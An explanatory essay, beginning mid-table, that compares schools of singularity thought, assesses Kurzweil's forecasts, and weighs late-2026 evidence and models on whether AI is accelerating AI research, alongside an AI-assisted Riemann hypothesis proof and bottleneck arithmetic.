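| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive |
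| Event horizon (the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange | Nobody can predict what happens after that |
| Intelligence explosion (the statistician I. J. Good) | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | The loop runs away and soon produces superintelligence |

Yudkowsky thought that the schools' modest claims supported one another but their bolder ones conflicted. For instance, progress can't stay on a smooth curve through the 2040s if a runaway loop throws it off that curve before then. People often mix up the schools, though. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on accelerating change lists Vinge as an advocate alongside Kurzweil and Moravec.

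Someone could believe that progress has been slowing for decades and still expect AI to speed it up enormously. Yudkowsky, who belongs to the intelligence-explosion school, could therefore consistently tell an audience that he was agnostic about past acceleration. Until recently, human brains did all research, and a participant in the forum discussion *Is technological change accelerating?* suggested, broadly in line with Kremer's growth model, that population growth had driven past progress. If so, progress should stagnate once birth rates fall in the most populous regions. But if machines can do research, a company can get more researchers by buying chips.

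A research loop doesn't have to run away, though. In the earlier feedback model, the percentage growth rate of AI capability $W$ is proportional to $N/W^h$, where $N$ is research effort and $h$ sets how quickly problems get harder. If AI does the research, $N$ rises with $W$. Suppose $N = W^k$. Then

$\frac{1}{W}\frac{dW}{dt} = c\,W^{k-h}$

where $c$ is a constant. Growth speeds up if $k$ is larger than $h$ and slows down if it is smaller. For example, suppose that doubling AI's capability doubles the research effort. If the remaining problems are then 1.5 times as hard, the next doubling takes 25% less time. If they are three times as hard, it takes 50% more.

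### How good are Kurzweil's dated forecasts?

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009. In 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov picked out seven of its predictions that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that 89 of the book's 108 predictions (82%) were entirely correct by the end of 2009, and that 13 more would come true within a few years, which would bring the total to 94.4%.

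IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie, argues that loopholes inflate this score. Kurzweil said that three-dimensional chips were already in common use, as he had predicted. But a 2008 market survey projected that they would have only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. He also counted his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses as a success because some existed, and said he had never predicted they would be common.

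Some of his successes were also easier than they look. Rennie points out that the French were already using almost three million terminals for online services in 1987, three years before the book that admirers credit with foreseeing the public internet. Easy predictions can hide failures on hard ones. A forecaster who makes 90 safe predictions, each with a 95% chance of coming true, and 10 bold ones that all fail will still score about 86% on average.

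Other people have scored him lower. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, split roughly evenly on whether the forecasts for 2009 were right. In 2020 another group judged 105 of the forecasts for 2019 and rated more than half clearly false. The volunteers had to interpret vague wording too, but they had no stake in the result.

The 2029 forecast has clearer terms because Kurzweil bet on it. He and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by then. Three judges will each question every candidate for two hours. Computers have already passed easier versions. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a person picked the AI as the human 73% of the time.

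Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has aged well compared with other experts' forecasts. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. But Kurzweil expected researchers to reach human-level AI by reverse engineering the brain, and his formula for the price of computing was too optimistic. If AI reaches human level by 2029, he will have been right about the date partly for the wrong reasons. He could correctly answer that cheap computing made today's neural networks possible, whatever method researchers used. But steady exponential growth in computing would have been enough, so this doesn't support his claim that growth rates themselves rise.

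### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That share doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, since AI could lead many tasks that weren't slowing the research down.

The most detailed outside evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Between August and October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of the company's employees. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

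That estimate is very uncertain. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that scores on a combined index of many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, most of which fit the data about equally well, give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may exaggerate the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

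Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One employee told the evaluators that researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

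### Why twice as fast may need ten times the labour

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company could still be progressing only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the team that studied Anthropic.

Cotra notes that models improve through both better software and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up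 the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that ten times as much labour is needed.

The staff's answers are close to that figure, but people are often bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. Anthropic may also have bought more computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

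$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is computing for experiments. To triple progress with labour alone, a company would need about 7.4 times as much of it. If the company also tripled its computing for experiments, three times as much labour would be enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to buy more computing for them, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The research loop would then depend partly on how quickly companies can buy chips, which makes a runaway loop less likely.

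### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report appeared, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI will reach the level of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which roughly means that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

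The group combined several methods. In the table, "research taste" is the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

| What the method extends | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
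| Extra speed-up from each further gain in benchmark scores | July to December 2027 |
| Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods aren't independent, because most of them rely on about a year of data from Anthropic. The research-taste method doesn't assume that progress will speed up further, so a forecast of 2027 doesn't require the loop to get stronger. But the method does assume that the recent pace is real and will last. It therefore extrapolates from a recent trend, much as Kurzweil did, but with a year of data instead of a century.

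The forecasts also depend heavily on how one interprets METR's results. Lifland and colleagues took them to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the true speed-up is 1.4 and AI accounts for half of it, AI's contribution is only a factor of 1.2. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November at less than 4%. The model may have been wrong, but the measurement may also have been too high.

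Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration either. He also reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the meaning of a solved problem

Outside AI research, mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can solve very hard research problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's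 *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. A version of 76,000 lines appeared within five days, and would take less than a month to read at the same pace. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician from outside the company, confirmed the shorter version with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

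Two months earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, had objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In the spring, Tao had urged mathematicians to keep all their broader goals in mind, "not just the ones that can be efficiently resolved by computers" (quoted in Simons Foundation, *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference*, 2026). The mathematician William Thurston expressed a similar view in a 1994 essay, writing that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026). Mathematicians value hard problems largely because trying to solve them leads to new ideas. For example, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem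 gave number theorists methods that they have since used on many other problems.

This is a strong objection to measuring mathematical progress by counting solved problems. If an AI proves a theorem and nobody learns why it is true, much of the expected benefit is missing. But a proof can lead to understanding, since people can study it, shorten it and look for the idea that makes it work. The research loop also doesn't depend on human understanding in the same way. A company can use a better training method even if none of its staff can explain why it works, although the resulting model would be harder to trust.

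Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked this way and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is important evidence against an imminent runaway loop, because much of AI research is deciding which questions are worth asking. The result may not hold for long, though, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

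### How one slow step limits the whole

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But they argue that human and organizational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly AI affects society. They give the example of medicine, where clinical trials would still take years even if AI discovered drugs much faster.

A short calculation shows why a slow step matters so much. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor of $s$, and the steps have to follow one another, the work takes

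$T = (1 - f) + \frac{f}{s}$

of the time it took before. If half the work becomes ten times as fast, $T$ is 0.5 + 0.05, or 55%. The whole job is then only 1.8 times as fast. The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

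If half the work continues at its current speed, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall pace. The same formula could also explain the figures from Anthropic. If AI made a little over half of the company's research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, its research overall would go twice as fast.

The calculation assumes that the slow share stays slow. Kapoor and colleagues treat bottlenecks as a starting point for reform, and ask whether regulators could rely more on computer simulations of drugs. Companies can also do more at once. If researchers ran ten times as many eight-year trials, patients would eventually get many more new drugs each year, though each drug would still take eight years to test. This would require far more patients and doctors, which AI can't supply.

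Many people who expect very rapid change think that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. It could remove some, for instance by designing better trials or persuading regulators to approve them. But some trials have to follow patients for years to see how long they survive, and superintelligence could shorten these only by finding an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival. Finding that sign may itself require long studies.

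### What would favour each side?

The AI Futures Project and Kapoor and colleagues largely make claims about different things, so both could be right. Superhuman AI researchers could arrive in 2027 while hospitals, courts and building sites change slowly. Testing each side's claims would therefore require different observations.

Anthropic's pace over the next year or two should help show how strong the research loop is. If AI makes the company's researchers another four times as fast but a fixed share of the work stays slow, as in the calculation above, overall progress would rise from twice the old pace to only about 2.15 times. In Cotra's simple model, the same speed-up would raise it to about 3.5 times, before allowing for harder problems. The larger rise would favour the AI Futures Project's view, especially if computing for experiments didn't grow faster. So would similar speed-ups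 at other companies, or AI-written research that expert reviewers accept. If benchmark scores keep rising but reviewers keep rejecting AI-written papers, that would favour the view of Kapoor and colleagues.

Better evidence about AI's effects on society would come from areas where progress has been slow so far. If the time from a drug's first human trial to its approval fell from about eight years to three, or if American productivity grew for several years at more than the 2.8% a year it averaged from 1995 to 2004, human and organizational change would look like a weaker constraint than Kapoor and colleagues expect. If AI became far more capable while these figures barely moved, their view that such change is a strong constraint would look much stronger.

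Evidence for the research loop wouldn't necessarily support Kurzweil's law. If fields speed up only after AI has taken over much of their research, the loop explains the change better than a law that has supposedly applied throughout history. Kurzweil's case would be stronger if doubling times were also shortening in technologies developed with little help from AI.
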